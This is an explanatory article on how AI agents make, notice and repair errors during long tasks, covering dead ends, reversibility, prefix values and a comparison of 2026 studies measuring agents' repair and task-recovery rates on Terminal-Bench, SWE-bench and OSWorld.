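# Recoverable and unrecoverable errors in AI agent runs

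## What separates a slip from an error that decides the outcome?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as typing a command or clicking a button, and reading the result. People use agents to repair software, operate websites, edit spreadsheets and answer research questions, and a single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. Some of the mistakes agents make are slips, as when an agent types into the wrong box, sees that the page has not reacted as expected, and types into the right one. Other mistakes decide the outcome, sometimes long before anything looks wrong, because every later action builds on them. Researchers want to tell the two apart so that developers can add checks for the mistakes that cause a task to fail, and operators can stop paying for a task that is already lost.

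### The loop, the budget and the test

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the *scaffold* (or *harness* in several papers), turns that text into actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scaffold's jobs as building the context that the model reads, calling tools, tracking state, and scheduling checks and recovery.

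One turn of this loop is a *step*. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divide each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment sends back. The full ordered record of one attempt at a task is a *run*; many papers call it a trajectory. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as

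$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$

where $g$ is the goal, $\tau_{\le t}$ is the record up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, a probability distribution over possible next actions. The next action is a random draw, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The draw also depends on the whole record, so a false assumption that enters at step 2 can still shape the choice at step 20.

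A run ends when the agent submits its work or uses up its *step budget*. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 100 steps per task. The agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in a minimal scaffold called mini-swe-agent. Its runs took 61 steps on average, and 8% of them hit the limit. Mistakes use up steps even when the agent repairs them. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failed attempts can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

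An *outcome test* usually gives only a pass or a fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Failure as a Process* that Terminal-Bench, a command-line test set, scores only the final state of the machine and gives no credit for intermediate actions. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the run was free of errors, and a fail doesn't show which step in a sixty-step run caused it.

Six test sets come up again and again in this research:

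- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from software projects on GitHub. The agent changes the code, and the project's tests decide.
- Terminal-Bench has tasks in a command line inside an isolated container. Zhao and colleagues drew on 240 of them; version 2.0 has 89, each with an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
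- OSWorld has tasks in desktop and browser applications, which the agent operates through the graphical screen. The corrected release, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks by the count in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a tracker that a start-up maintains.
- Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, again by Yutori's count.
- GAIA has questions for general-purpose assistants, whose answers the agent must work out by searching, reading files and calculating.
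- tau-bench has customer-service cases. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a company policy, and the test compares the final database with the correct one.

The labels on these sets can mislead. Rahman and colleagues classify Terminal-Bench as "computer use", a term most researchers reserve for agents that operate graphical interfaces, as in OSWorld. Some failures also don't come from anything the agent did. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, found that CAPTCHAs, blocked connections and changing web pages had gradually made the benchmark's results less reliable.

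### Errors, failures and two meanings of recovery

Zhao and colleagues use *error* for a problematic step inside a run and *failure* only for the final outcome. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues borrow from dependable computing, the engineering field concerned with fault tolerance, and define an error as a wrong state that may or may not lead to a failure. The two definitions usually apply to the same episode, since a wrong step leaves behind a wrong state, such as a file in the wrong folder or a false statement in the record. The difference matters for repair because an agent cannot take back a step and can only remove its effect.

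Rahman and colleagues gave their annotators a stricter rule. A step is an error only if it commits the agent to something (looking at a file does not count), is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. The second condition guards against hindsight, so a reasonable guess with a bad result is not an error. The third is better read as meaning that the step puts the run off course until a later step brings it back. Read literally, it would make every error fatal, but Rahman and colleagues also count runs that contain an error and still pass.

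In one web run collected by Duan and colleagues, an agent recovers from a slip within a few steps. While filling in a flight search on the Delta website, it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It identifies the problem in its reasoning at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the Delta site and resumes the search.

In a *local repair*, the agent removes the effect of one particular error. For each error, Duan and colleagues defined an observable state that would show the obstacle was gone, and they dated the repair to the first step that reached that state. The agent does not have to mention its mistake. For example, if it switches back and forth between two product pages without making progress and then buys the right product, that counts as a repair.

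Rahman and colleagues use "recovery" differently, to mean that a run solves the task despite containing an error. *Task recovery* is a clearer name for this, because an agent can repair an error locally and still fail the task, or leave the error unrepaired and still complete the task. ReInBench, a collection by Duan and colleagues of runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on OSWorld tasks and by GPT-5 on web tasks, includes 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none.

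Of the runs that repaired every known error, 40% still failed, perhaps because the repairs took too many steps or because the agent could not do the rest of the task. Of the runs that repaired none, 20% passed, presumably because the errors did not affect anything the outcome test checked. Partial repair did no better than none, which fits the idea that one unrepaired error is enough to make a task fail. But a run needs at least two errors to be partially repaired, so those runs may simply have had harder tasks. The gap between 60% and 20% also overstates the effect of repair, probably because agents are more likely both to repair their errors and to finish when the task is easy.

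### A directory change that did nothing

One of the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated contains the other kind of error. GPT-5, in the scaffold Terminus2, had to build a website inside a code repository and record the result with git, a program that tracks changes to files. The agent began in a folder called /app. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed, leaving the agent in /app, but the terminal printed nothing. A command line also prints nothing when such a move succeeds, and the agent mistook the blank response for success.

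At step 6 the agent set up a git branch and started on the site, still in /app, and it never returned to the question of which directory it was in. Annotators call this the *lock-in step*, after which they see no successful correction. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote pages without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to the repository, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository. This was the first visible sign of trouble, 21 steps after the mistake and 17 after the lock-in.

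Zhao and colleagues label step 2 the *decisive error*, the error that determines the eventual failure. They assign this label after seeing the whole run. The decisive error need not be the *first mistake*, which is the earliest wrong step, whether or not the agent repairs it. In this run they appear to be the same step. Annotators using a different rule might still choose another step. The command at step 2 was sensible given the agent's evidence, so a strict reader of Rahman and colleagues' rule could place the error at step 3, where the agent relied on a result it had not checked.

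The mistake at the start is a *root fault*, a fresh error. The pages that followed were sound except for their location, so writing them was a *cascade error*, one that follows from an earlier error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for long data analyses, counts a later piece of work as a cascade error only if it uses the wrong earlier result, adds no new error of its own, and would come out right or nearly right once someone corrected that earlier result. The website meets all three conditions. If the agent had been in the repository at step 3, the same sixteen steps would have built the site in the right place. Other cases are harder to classify. When two language models sorted mistakes into root faults and cascade errors for Rahman and colleagues, the models' agreement reached 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

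The directory command looks no worse than typing "SEA" into an address bar. In each case the agent was in the wrong place and hadn't noticed. The web agent had one misplaced entry to undo, while the terminal agent had a whole website and by then had gone twenty steps without running the short command that prints the current folder. Even at step 23 the files existed, and the agent may have been able to copy them into the repository. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean that they did not observe the agent recover, which is a weaker claim than that no sequence of actions could have reached the goal.

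### What repair is worth in numbers

If each step has a 3% chance of error, regardless of earlier steps, a 30-step run has a 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, chance of being error-free. If the agent repairs four in five errors, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error falls to 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the chance that the run ends with no unrepaired errors is 0.994³⁰, or about 83%. The ratio between these two probabilities grows with the length of the run.

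| Steps in the run | No error at all | No unrepaired error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 83% |
| 60 | 16% | 70% |
| 100 | 5% | 55% |

In this model, repairing four out of five errors has exactly the same effect as making one-fifth as many. The middle column also shows a rule of thumb from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the same reasoning to whole tasks. If an agent's failure rate per unit of task length is constant, doubling the length squares the chance of success. The paper describes its evidence for a constant rate as only suggestive.

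Errors in real runs are not independent, although the figures above assume they are. In software-engineering runs by several Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, Rahman and colleagues found that the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates replace the flat 3% and the agent still repairs four errors in five, the 83% drops to about 77%. The 40% chance of an error-free run does not change, because every step in such a run follows correct steps.

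Tasks also differ in how often an agent passes them. Shen and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each. It passed 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. An average error rate across all 150 tasks describes neither group. For the 28 it never passed, it is hard to say that any error decided the outcome, because the agent had almost no chance of passing even before its first step.

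Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built chains of up to 20 subtasks in which an agent calls the interfaces of a simulated online service, and ran 19 models on the subtasks singly and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If its failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7%. That estimate rests on only eleven simulated services, but its 90% interval (45.5% to 90.9%) is entirely above 35%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so errors elsewhere don't count. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to the models, because a model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the later part too.

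*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses independent errors as a baseline for comparison and argues that real agents probably don't decline as smoothly as that baseline implies. It interprets the evidence as showing that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

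## When is a state unrecoverable?

Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to describe an error in one recorded attempt. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, use a stricter notion that applies to the state itself, regardless of who is acting.

### Dead ends

In a classical planning problem, a state is a list of facts that hold, such as "the file is in the folder". An action adds some facts and deletes others, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

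Planning programs can overlook dead ends because many of them estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never deleted facts, which simplifies the calculation. Under this assumption an erased file still exists, so a dead end can look solvable. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined 30 standard planning domains and found that 24 of them contain no dead ends that this kind of estimate misses.

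When actions have uncertain results, planners use a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write $P^\pi(s)$ for the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ ever reaches the goal. The best achievable probability is

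$P^*(s) = \max_\pi P^\pi(s)$

and $s$ is a dead end when $P^*(s) = 0$.

A state with a one-in-a-million chance of success is therefore not a dead end, although giving up there may be sensible. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. If missing the concert costs the ticket price $D$, the traveller should give up once the expected cost of getting there reaches $D$, even if flights are still leaving. For climbers on Everest, a dead end means death, so no finite $D$ is appropriate. In that case, they look for the policy with the highest chance of success and use cost only to break ties.

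### The security condition

An agent usually gets no signal when it enters a dead end. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) covers agents that learn a policy by trial and reward. Such an agent can keep acting for a long time inside a dead end before it reaches the final state that registers as a failure. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the agent can recognize a bad final state, but they don't assume that it can recognize the dead ends that come before it.

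Their remedy is a limit on how often the agent may choose a risky action. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, state the *security condition* as follows. Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a dead end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads straight to a bad final state. For any level $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

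$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1 - \lambda$

If an action has at least an 80% chance of ruining the task, a secure policy picks it at most 20% of the time.

Checking this directly would require a list of all the dead ends. To avoid that, Fatemi and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else. Let $Q_D^*(s,a)$ be the best total reward the agent can expect after taking $a$ in $s$. Then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the smallest probability of a bad ending that any later choices can achieve. It is at least as large as $P_D + F_D$, because no later choice can rescue the agent from a dead end. So a policy that obeys

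$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$

satisfies the security condition for every $\lambda$ at once.

A secure policy never takes an action that is certain to lead to a dead end, but its guarantee about risky actions is weaker. Suppose an agent has ten actions, one safe and nine that each carry a 90% chance of a dead end. The security condition allows each risky action up to 10% of the time, so choosing uniformly at random satisfies it, but the agent ends up in a dead end 81% of the time. The condition limits each risky action separately and does not require the agent to prefer the safe one.

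The 2021 paper applies the method to hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Fatemi and colleagues estimate that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. These estimates come from neural networks trained on past treatments, and nobody could test them by trying a different treatment on the same patient. The networks also tend to overestimate the chance of a good outcome, which makes them more likely to miss a dead end than to report a false one.

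### Reversibility and recoverability

*Reversibility* concerns whether the agent can restore an earlier state, and *recoverability* concerns whether it can still reach the goal. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action within $K$ steps as

$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_\pi \, p_\pi(s \in \tau_{t+1:t+K+1} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)$

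The reversibility of action $a$ in state $s$ is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent returns to $s$ within $K$ steps of taking $a$. Without the step limit, the action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. The definition does not depend on the agent's goal.

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, shows the difference between an irreversible action and an unrecoverable state. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible action, for instance because a target square lies against a wall. Pushing a box there cannot be undone, but it is a correct move and the level can still be solved. Once a box is stuck in a corner away from any target, the level is lost, even though the player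 can still make reversible moves such as stepping left and then right again.

A reversible action can't create a dead end by itself, because if the agent could reach the goal before the action, it can go back and continue from there. In the stuck-box example, the level was already lost before the player took the reversible steps. Reversibility is therefore a useful safety check, but it is too strict as a test of whether the task can still succeed, since many Sokoban levels can only be solved with irreversible pushes.

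The argument also assumes that the agent has unlimited time to go back. Ferret shows a Sokoban push that takes 17 actions to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if it can be undone within a budget $k$. In its example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing a placed order means getting back to a cart with the item in it. That costs 3 if the order has not shipped and 12 if it has, because returning the item alone costs 10. These are best-case costs, and the worst-case cost has no upper limit because the item can sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking an action whose worst case has no acceptable bound.

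Some work on AI agents uses "recovery" to mean reversal. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, an agent has recovered when it returns to a chosen earlier state. The test is to repeat the action the agent originally took from that state and check that it leads to the same next state, since two screens can look alike while the underlying states differ. An agent that reached the goal by a different route would fail this test. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats the accuracy of the restored state and eventual task success as separate observations.

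### The prefix value

$P^*(s)$ describes what the best possible agent could do. An operator who has to decide whether to let a run continue needs to know what *this* agent will do with the steps it has left. Shen and colleagues define the *prefix value* for that purpose. If the agent may take at most $B$ steps on the task,

$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid h_t, \pi, B - t \text{ steps left})$

where $h_t$ is the task and the full record up to step $t$. The *prefix* is this record together with the state of the environment at step $t$. Shen and colleagues estimate $V$ by restarting the agent many times from the same prefix and counting the passes.

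The value depends on the agent even before the first step. Qwen3.5-9B failed every attempt at 65 of the 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the larger Qwen3.6-27B failed every attempt at 28. So there are at least 37 tasks that the larger model passed at least once and the smaller one never did.

Recovery also depends on how many steps the agent has left, so some of what looks like damage from a mistake is the agent running out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the restarted agent its full 100 steps instead of only those it had left, the *largest-drop step*, where the prefix value falls most, moved later in all ten of the Qwen3.5-9B runs they checked. For Qwen3.6-27B, it stayed within three steps of where it was in six of ten runs and moved later in the rest. They used only eight restarts per point, so part of the shift may be noise.

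The text in the agent's context also affects the value, because the model chooses each action based on all of it. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, on a problem in the plotting library matplotlib, Qwen3.6-27B ran a file search at step 6 that turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 restarts from before the search passed, compared with none of 32 from after it. The search changed no files, only the text in the model's context.

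For the same reason, restoring the environment does not necessarily restore the prefix value. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the outside world, some of which are permanent. It leaves out the tokens and time already used because they can't be recovered, but using them is what reduces $B - t$. Cutting back the context also has a drawback. According to *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for rolling agents back to earlier states, an agent's old record can mislead it after a rollback, but removing the record also removes the evidence of what the agent already tried.

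### Four senses of "unrecoverable"

If a step limit does not change how an agent behaves, the agent's prefix value is at most its chance of success with unlimited steps, which is at most the best possible agent's chance. The prefix value is therefore zero at a dead end, but it can also be zero in states that are not dead ends. People use "unrecoverable" for at least four different situations.

| Unrecoverable... | Condition | What might still save the task |
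|---|---|---|
| for any agent | $P^*(s) = 0$ | Nothing the agent can do |
| for this agent | Its chance of success is zero however many steps it has | Another model, or new information in the context |
| within this budget | $V(h_t) = 0$ | More steps |
| in the sense that nobody saw a recovery | The recorded run contains no successful repair | Possibly the same agent on another attempt |

Suppose a terminal agent has to report a company's total sales from a file called orders.csv, and at step 40 of 100 it deletes the file while clearing disk space. If no copy exists and the figures can't be worked out from anything else, no agent can complete the task except by guessing the total correctly. But $P^*$ is a maximum over all policies, and one of those policies types exactly that number, so under a literal reading of the definition, this state is not a dead end. For language-model agents, it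 makes more sense to count only policies that use information the agent could obtain.

Now suppose a nightly backup exists in a folder outside the project, and the agent doesn't know about it. One copy command would restore the file, so the state is not a dead end. But if this agent never looks outside the project folder and always makes up the missing sales figures, it will fail no matter how many steps it has, so the task is unrecoverable for it. An operator could make the task recoverable without changing anything on disk, by adding one sentence to the context saying where the backups are.

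A more thorough agent might search the whole disk. Suppose it needs 15 steps to find the backup and another 20 to write the report. With 60 steps left after the deletion, it has enough steps to do both. If it had deleted the file at step 80, it would have had only 20 steps left, and the task would have been unrecoverable within the budget, even though the agent could have repaired the damage.

Finally, suppose the agent finds the backup in three attempts out of ten. An annotator who reads one failed run sees the agent delete the file, look in the wrong place and give up, and may well conclude that the deletion was fatal. Zhao and colleagues use "fatal" in this sense. But the agent still had a 30% chance of success after the deletion, so it would fail seven times in ten from that point. The transcript would also look the same whether or not the backup existed, because the agent never opened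 the folder that would contain it.

Repeated restarts provide better evidence. Shen and colleagues define the *point of no return* as the earliest step from which the prefix value stays below a small threshold. They set the threshold at 15% and require the upper end of a 95% confidence bound to fall below it. Twenty-four restarts without a pass meet that standard. An agent with a true 10% chance of success would fail 24 times in a row about 8% of the time, so the result shows that the chance is small, but not that it is zero. The result also applies only to that agent, with that context and that many steps left. In the example, an agent that always invents the sales figures would fail all 24 restarts even though the backup is still on the disk.

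## How often do agents repair their own mistakes?

Restarting an agent 24 times from a single point is expensive, so most figures on repair come from people who read finished runs and mark the errors. Three studies from 2026 did this for more than a thousand runs each. Zhao and colleagues report that 71% of solved runs contain at least one error. Rahman and colleagues report that agents solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contain a mistake. Duan and colleagues report that agents repair 54.8% of their errors on OSWorld tasks. These percentages have different denominators (solved runs, runs with a mistake, and individual errors), and the annotators also defined errors differently.

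### Where the runs and the labels came from

Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) ran seven models in each of three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Kimi K2 Instruct and Devstral 2, and the scaffolds were MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2. Running all 21 combinations on 240 tasks would have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. To compare the combinations on the same tasks, they kept only 89 tasks, which gave 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Leaving out runs that timed out may bias the sample, as they acknowledge, because an agent stuck on an error is more likely to run out of time.

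Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and people then read the run and decided on the final labels. Two annotators reviewed every failed run, and their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa. Both saw the same draft, which tends to raise agreement. The scores cover only failed runs, whereas the 71% comes from solved ones.

Rahman and colleagues (September 2026) analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 on BixBench, whose questions require an agent to analyse biological data. The terminal and software runs came from existing collections and used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2 Instruct. For BixBench, they ran eight Claude, Gemini and GPT models themselves, up to GPT-5.5. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, using the strict definition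 of an error described earlier. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. A third annotator settled disagreements. They used part of the corpus to build a benchmark called Traverse.

These two samples are not independent. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from CodeTracer, a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also used. All five models in the later study's terminal runs also appear in the earlier study, and many of the individual runs may be the same.

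Duan and colleagues (October 2026) built ReInBench from runs by agents that work through graphical interfaces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 produced 986 runs on 358 OSWorld tasks, and GPT-5 produced 273 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks in a web scaffold called SeeAct. Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, marked the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every mark and, where the models disagreed, reviewed the whole run together. Unlike the first-mistake labels in Traverse, these labels cover every error in a run and record separately whether the agent repaired it.

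Annotators had less evidence for the web runs, which have no screenshots or complete copies of the pages. They had to judge repairs from the agent's output, the feedback on its actions and data about the page elements it selected. Some web repairs may not appear in those records.

### The rates and their denominators

| Study | What the rate counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, terminal tasks | Solved runs that contain an error | about 433 of 610 | 71% |
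| Rahman and colleagues, three test sets | Runs with a first mistake that still solve the task | 343 of about 1,126 | 30.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, OSWorld | Errors that the agent repairs | 659 of 1,202 | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web | Errors that the agent repairs | 66 of 201 | 32.8% |

The 71% measures how common errors are among successful runs. It isn't a repair rate, because it leaves out every run in which an error led to failure. The 30.5% is a rate of task recovery and includes those runs, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes the agent repaired from mistakes the outcome test didn't cover.

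The last two rows are local repair rates, which count single errors and can be much higher than the rate for whole runs. In ReInBench, runs with at least one error have 1.9 errors on average. An agent that independently repaired each of two errors with a probability of 54.8% would repair both in only 30% of runs.

The gap between 54.8% on OSWorld and 32.8% on the web is hard to interpret. Errors may well be harder to repair on the websites, but the web runs also used a different model and scaffold and were less well recorded.

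### Do the figures agree?

Adding the failed runs to the denominator turns the result from Zhao and colleagues into a task recovery rate. If every failed run contains an error, then 1,617 runs contain one (433 solved and 1,184 failed), and agents solved about 27% of them. That is close to the 30.5% from Traverse.

The assumption matches their own labels, because they named a decisive error in every failed run. But 8.8% of those errors are obstacles in the environment that the agent did not cause. Excluding these runs gives a recovery rate of 29%. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found no single mistake in 43% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, and they describe such failures as building up gradually. If the same share applied to the 1,184 failed runs, about 675 would contain a locatable mistake, and the recovery rate would rise to 39%. So the same 433 solved runs could give a recovery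 rate of anywhere from 27% to 39%, depending on how annotators treat failed runs with no single decisive mistake.

The 27% and 30.5% figures are also close partly by chance, because of the mix of tasks. After a first mistake, agents in Rahman and colleagues' study solved 72% of SWE-bench runs, 19% of Terminal-Bench runs and about 2 of 38 BixBench runs. Terminal-Bench accounted for 829 of the roughly 1,126 runs with a mistake, which lowered the study's overall rate. With equal numbers of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs, that rate would have been about 45%.

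On Terminal-Bench alone, the two figures are 19% and 27%, but the labels behind them differ much more. Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in 23% of solved runs, while Zhao and colleagues found one in 71%. The models overlap, and many of the runs probably do too, so most of this gap must come from how the annotators defined an error.

An agent might call a program that isn't installed, read the error message and install it. Zhao and colleagues call any problematic step an error, so they would probably count this as an error and a quick repair. Under the rule in Traverse, it would probably not be an error, because trying the program was reasonable on the evidence and did not send the task off course. A strict definition therefore leaves out many small errors that agents repair easily. The remaining errors are harder to recover from, so the recovery rate is lower even though the agents behaved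 the same way.

The 72% on SWE-bench needs a similar check. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to the environment, where a software project's tests and error messages expose mistakes that the agent's own reasoning misses. Their percentages also imply that agents solve the task in about 76% of runs where annotators marked no mistake. Of the 259 runs with a marked mistake, about 186 passed and 73 failed. Half of all failed runs have no marked mistake, so roughly 73 of the 306 runs without one also failed, and the other 233 passed.

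| Test set | Solved, no marked mistake | Solved, with a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 76% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench | about 50% | 19% |

On SWE-bench, a marked mistake is associated with a drop of only about four points. Agents may be repairing nearly all of these mistakes, or many of the mistakes may never have threatened the result, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. On Terminal-Bench the drop is about 31 points, so a marked mistake there is clearly a sign that a run is in trouble. The left-hand column comes from rounded percentages and could be off by a few points. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery result and the contrast between kinds of task as "directional" because these findings rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

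### How long a repair takes

In ReInBench, the median time from an error to its repair was two steps on OSWorld and three on the web. Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to repair varied much more. When an agent visibly recognised an OSWorld error and repaired it, the repair came within two steps of recognition 73.3% of the time. The longest repairs took 78 steps on OSWorld and 48 on the web. In 172 of the 725 repairs, Duan and colleagues could not identify any step at which the agent noticed the problem.

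These medians cover only successful repairs. An error that the agent was still trying to fix when the run ended counts as unrepaired, so an operator can't use the medians to estimate how long a random error will take to fix.

Repairs took longer in the terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues, with a median of five steps for successful attempts and 12 for failed ones. They measured the time until the agent returned to a successful path, while ReInBench measures only until the particular obstacle is gone. The amount of work in a step also differs between the two settings, because one terminal command can do what takes several clicks on a screen.

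Zhao and colleagues conclude from the gap between the medians of five and 12 steps that a repair which has gone on longer than usual rarely succeeds, and that agents should limit the effort they spend on it. The two medians don't establish this. A successful attempt stops when it succeeds, but a failed one continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps, so failed attempts would be longer even if continuing were always worthwhile. If each step had a 10% chance of completing the repair, however long the attempt had lasted, and every agent gave up after 12 steps, successful attempts would have a median of five steps and failed ones a median of 12, as in the data. Yet a thirteenth step would be as likely to complete the repair as the first. To choose a sensible limit, a developer needs to know how often a repair succeeds on the next step after, say, ten steps without success.

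A step limit can also hide repairs by ending a run before the agent finishes them. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen on 100 cooking tasks without time delays, such as waiting for a pot to boil, and 100 with them. Each run stopped once it exceeded 1.5 times the fewest steps needed to finish the task, so if the best plan took 20 steps, the agent had ten left for all its mistakes and repairs. GPT-4o solved 47 of the tasks without delays and 11 of those with them.

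The study used repeated transitions as a rough measure of poor repair, assuming that an agent that keeps making the same move is not recovering. Only a few of the 58 solved runs had any repeats. With so few solved runs and so little time to spare, this result can't show how often GPT-4o would have repaired its errors given more time.

### Differences between models

Of the three large studies, only ReInBench reports repair rates for each model. The first and third columns below are calculated from its counts of runs, errors and repairs on OSWorld.

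| Model | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest repair rate, but Kimi K2.5 leaves slightly fewer errors unrepaired per run because it makes fewer errors. Ranking by repair rate alone would therefore put these two in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the computer's final state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest repair rate of the three and leaves about three times as many errors unrepaired per run as either of the others.

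Some of the difference could come from the tasks, since a model that fails only on hard tasks has mostly hard errors to repair. So Duan and colleagues also compared the models on the tasks where all three made errors. The repair rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models stayed at about 20 points, while Kimi's rate fell by eight points, to well below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. All three models took a median of two steps to repair an error when they succeeded.

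The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three models did so on only 7.8%, and a single model did so on 52.9%. Chance may explain much of this pattern, because each model attempted each task only once, and the same model can make an error on one attempt and avoid or repair it on the next. The models could also have different strengths.

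Completeness checks during annotation left 304 of the 360 selected runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 339 of 360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the missing runs were the messiest, the true gap between the two models is probably larger. The improvement between two Claude models released in the same year is also a reason for caution about the other studies, whose coding and terminal runs come from models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

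### Does repairing errors make agents succeed?

Agents in ReInBench completed the task in about 60% of runs where they repaired every error and about 20% of other runs, though easier tasks probably explain part of that gap. On average, agents repaired 71.9% of the errors in a successful run and 37.8% in an unsuccessful one. Duan and colleagues say only that repair "can support" task completion, and the data do not justify a stronger claim because repairs were not randomly assigned.

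Task difficulty could even produce the whole gap. For example, half the tasks might be easy and half hard. On easy tasks, an agent might repair all its errors 80% of the time and solve the task 70% of the time, compared with 20% and 10% on hard tasks. If repair made no difference to the outcome within either group, the agent would still solve 58% of the tasks with every error repaired and 22% of the others across both groups, almost the same as the real gap. Repair surely does help in many real runs, such as when a test fails until the agent moves a file out of the wrong folder, but the completion rates can't measure how much it helps.

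The pooled figures also mix models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves more errors unrepaired than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it is also worse at the rest of the task, its runs will be concentrated in the groups that repair few errors and will lower those groups' completion rates for reasons unrelated to repair. Run length can also distort the comparison, because an agent that stops early has less time to repair its errors and finish the work.

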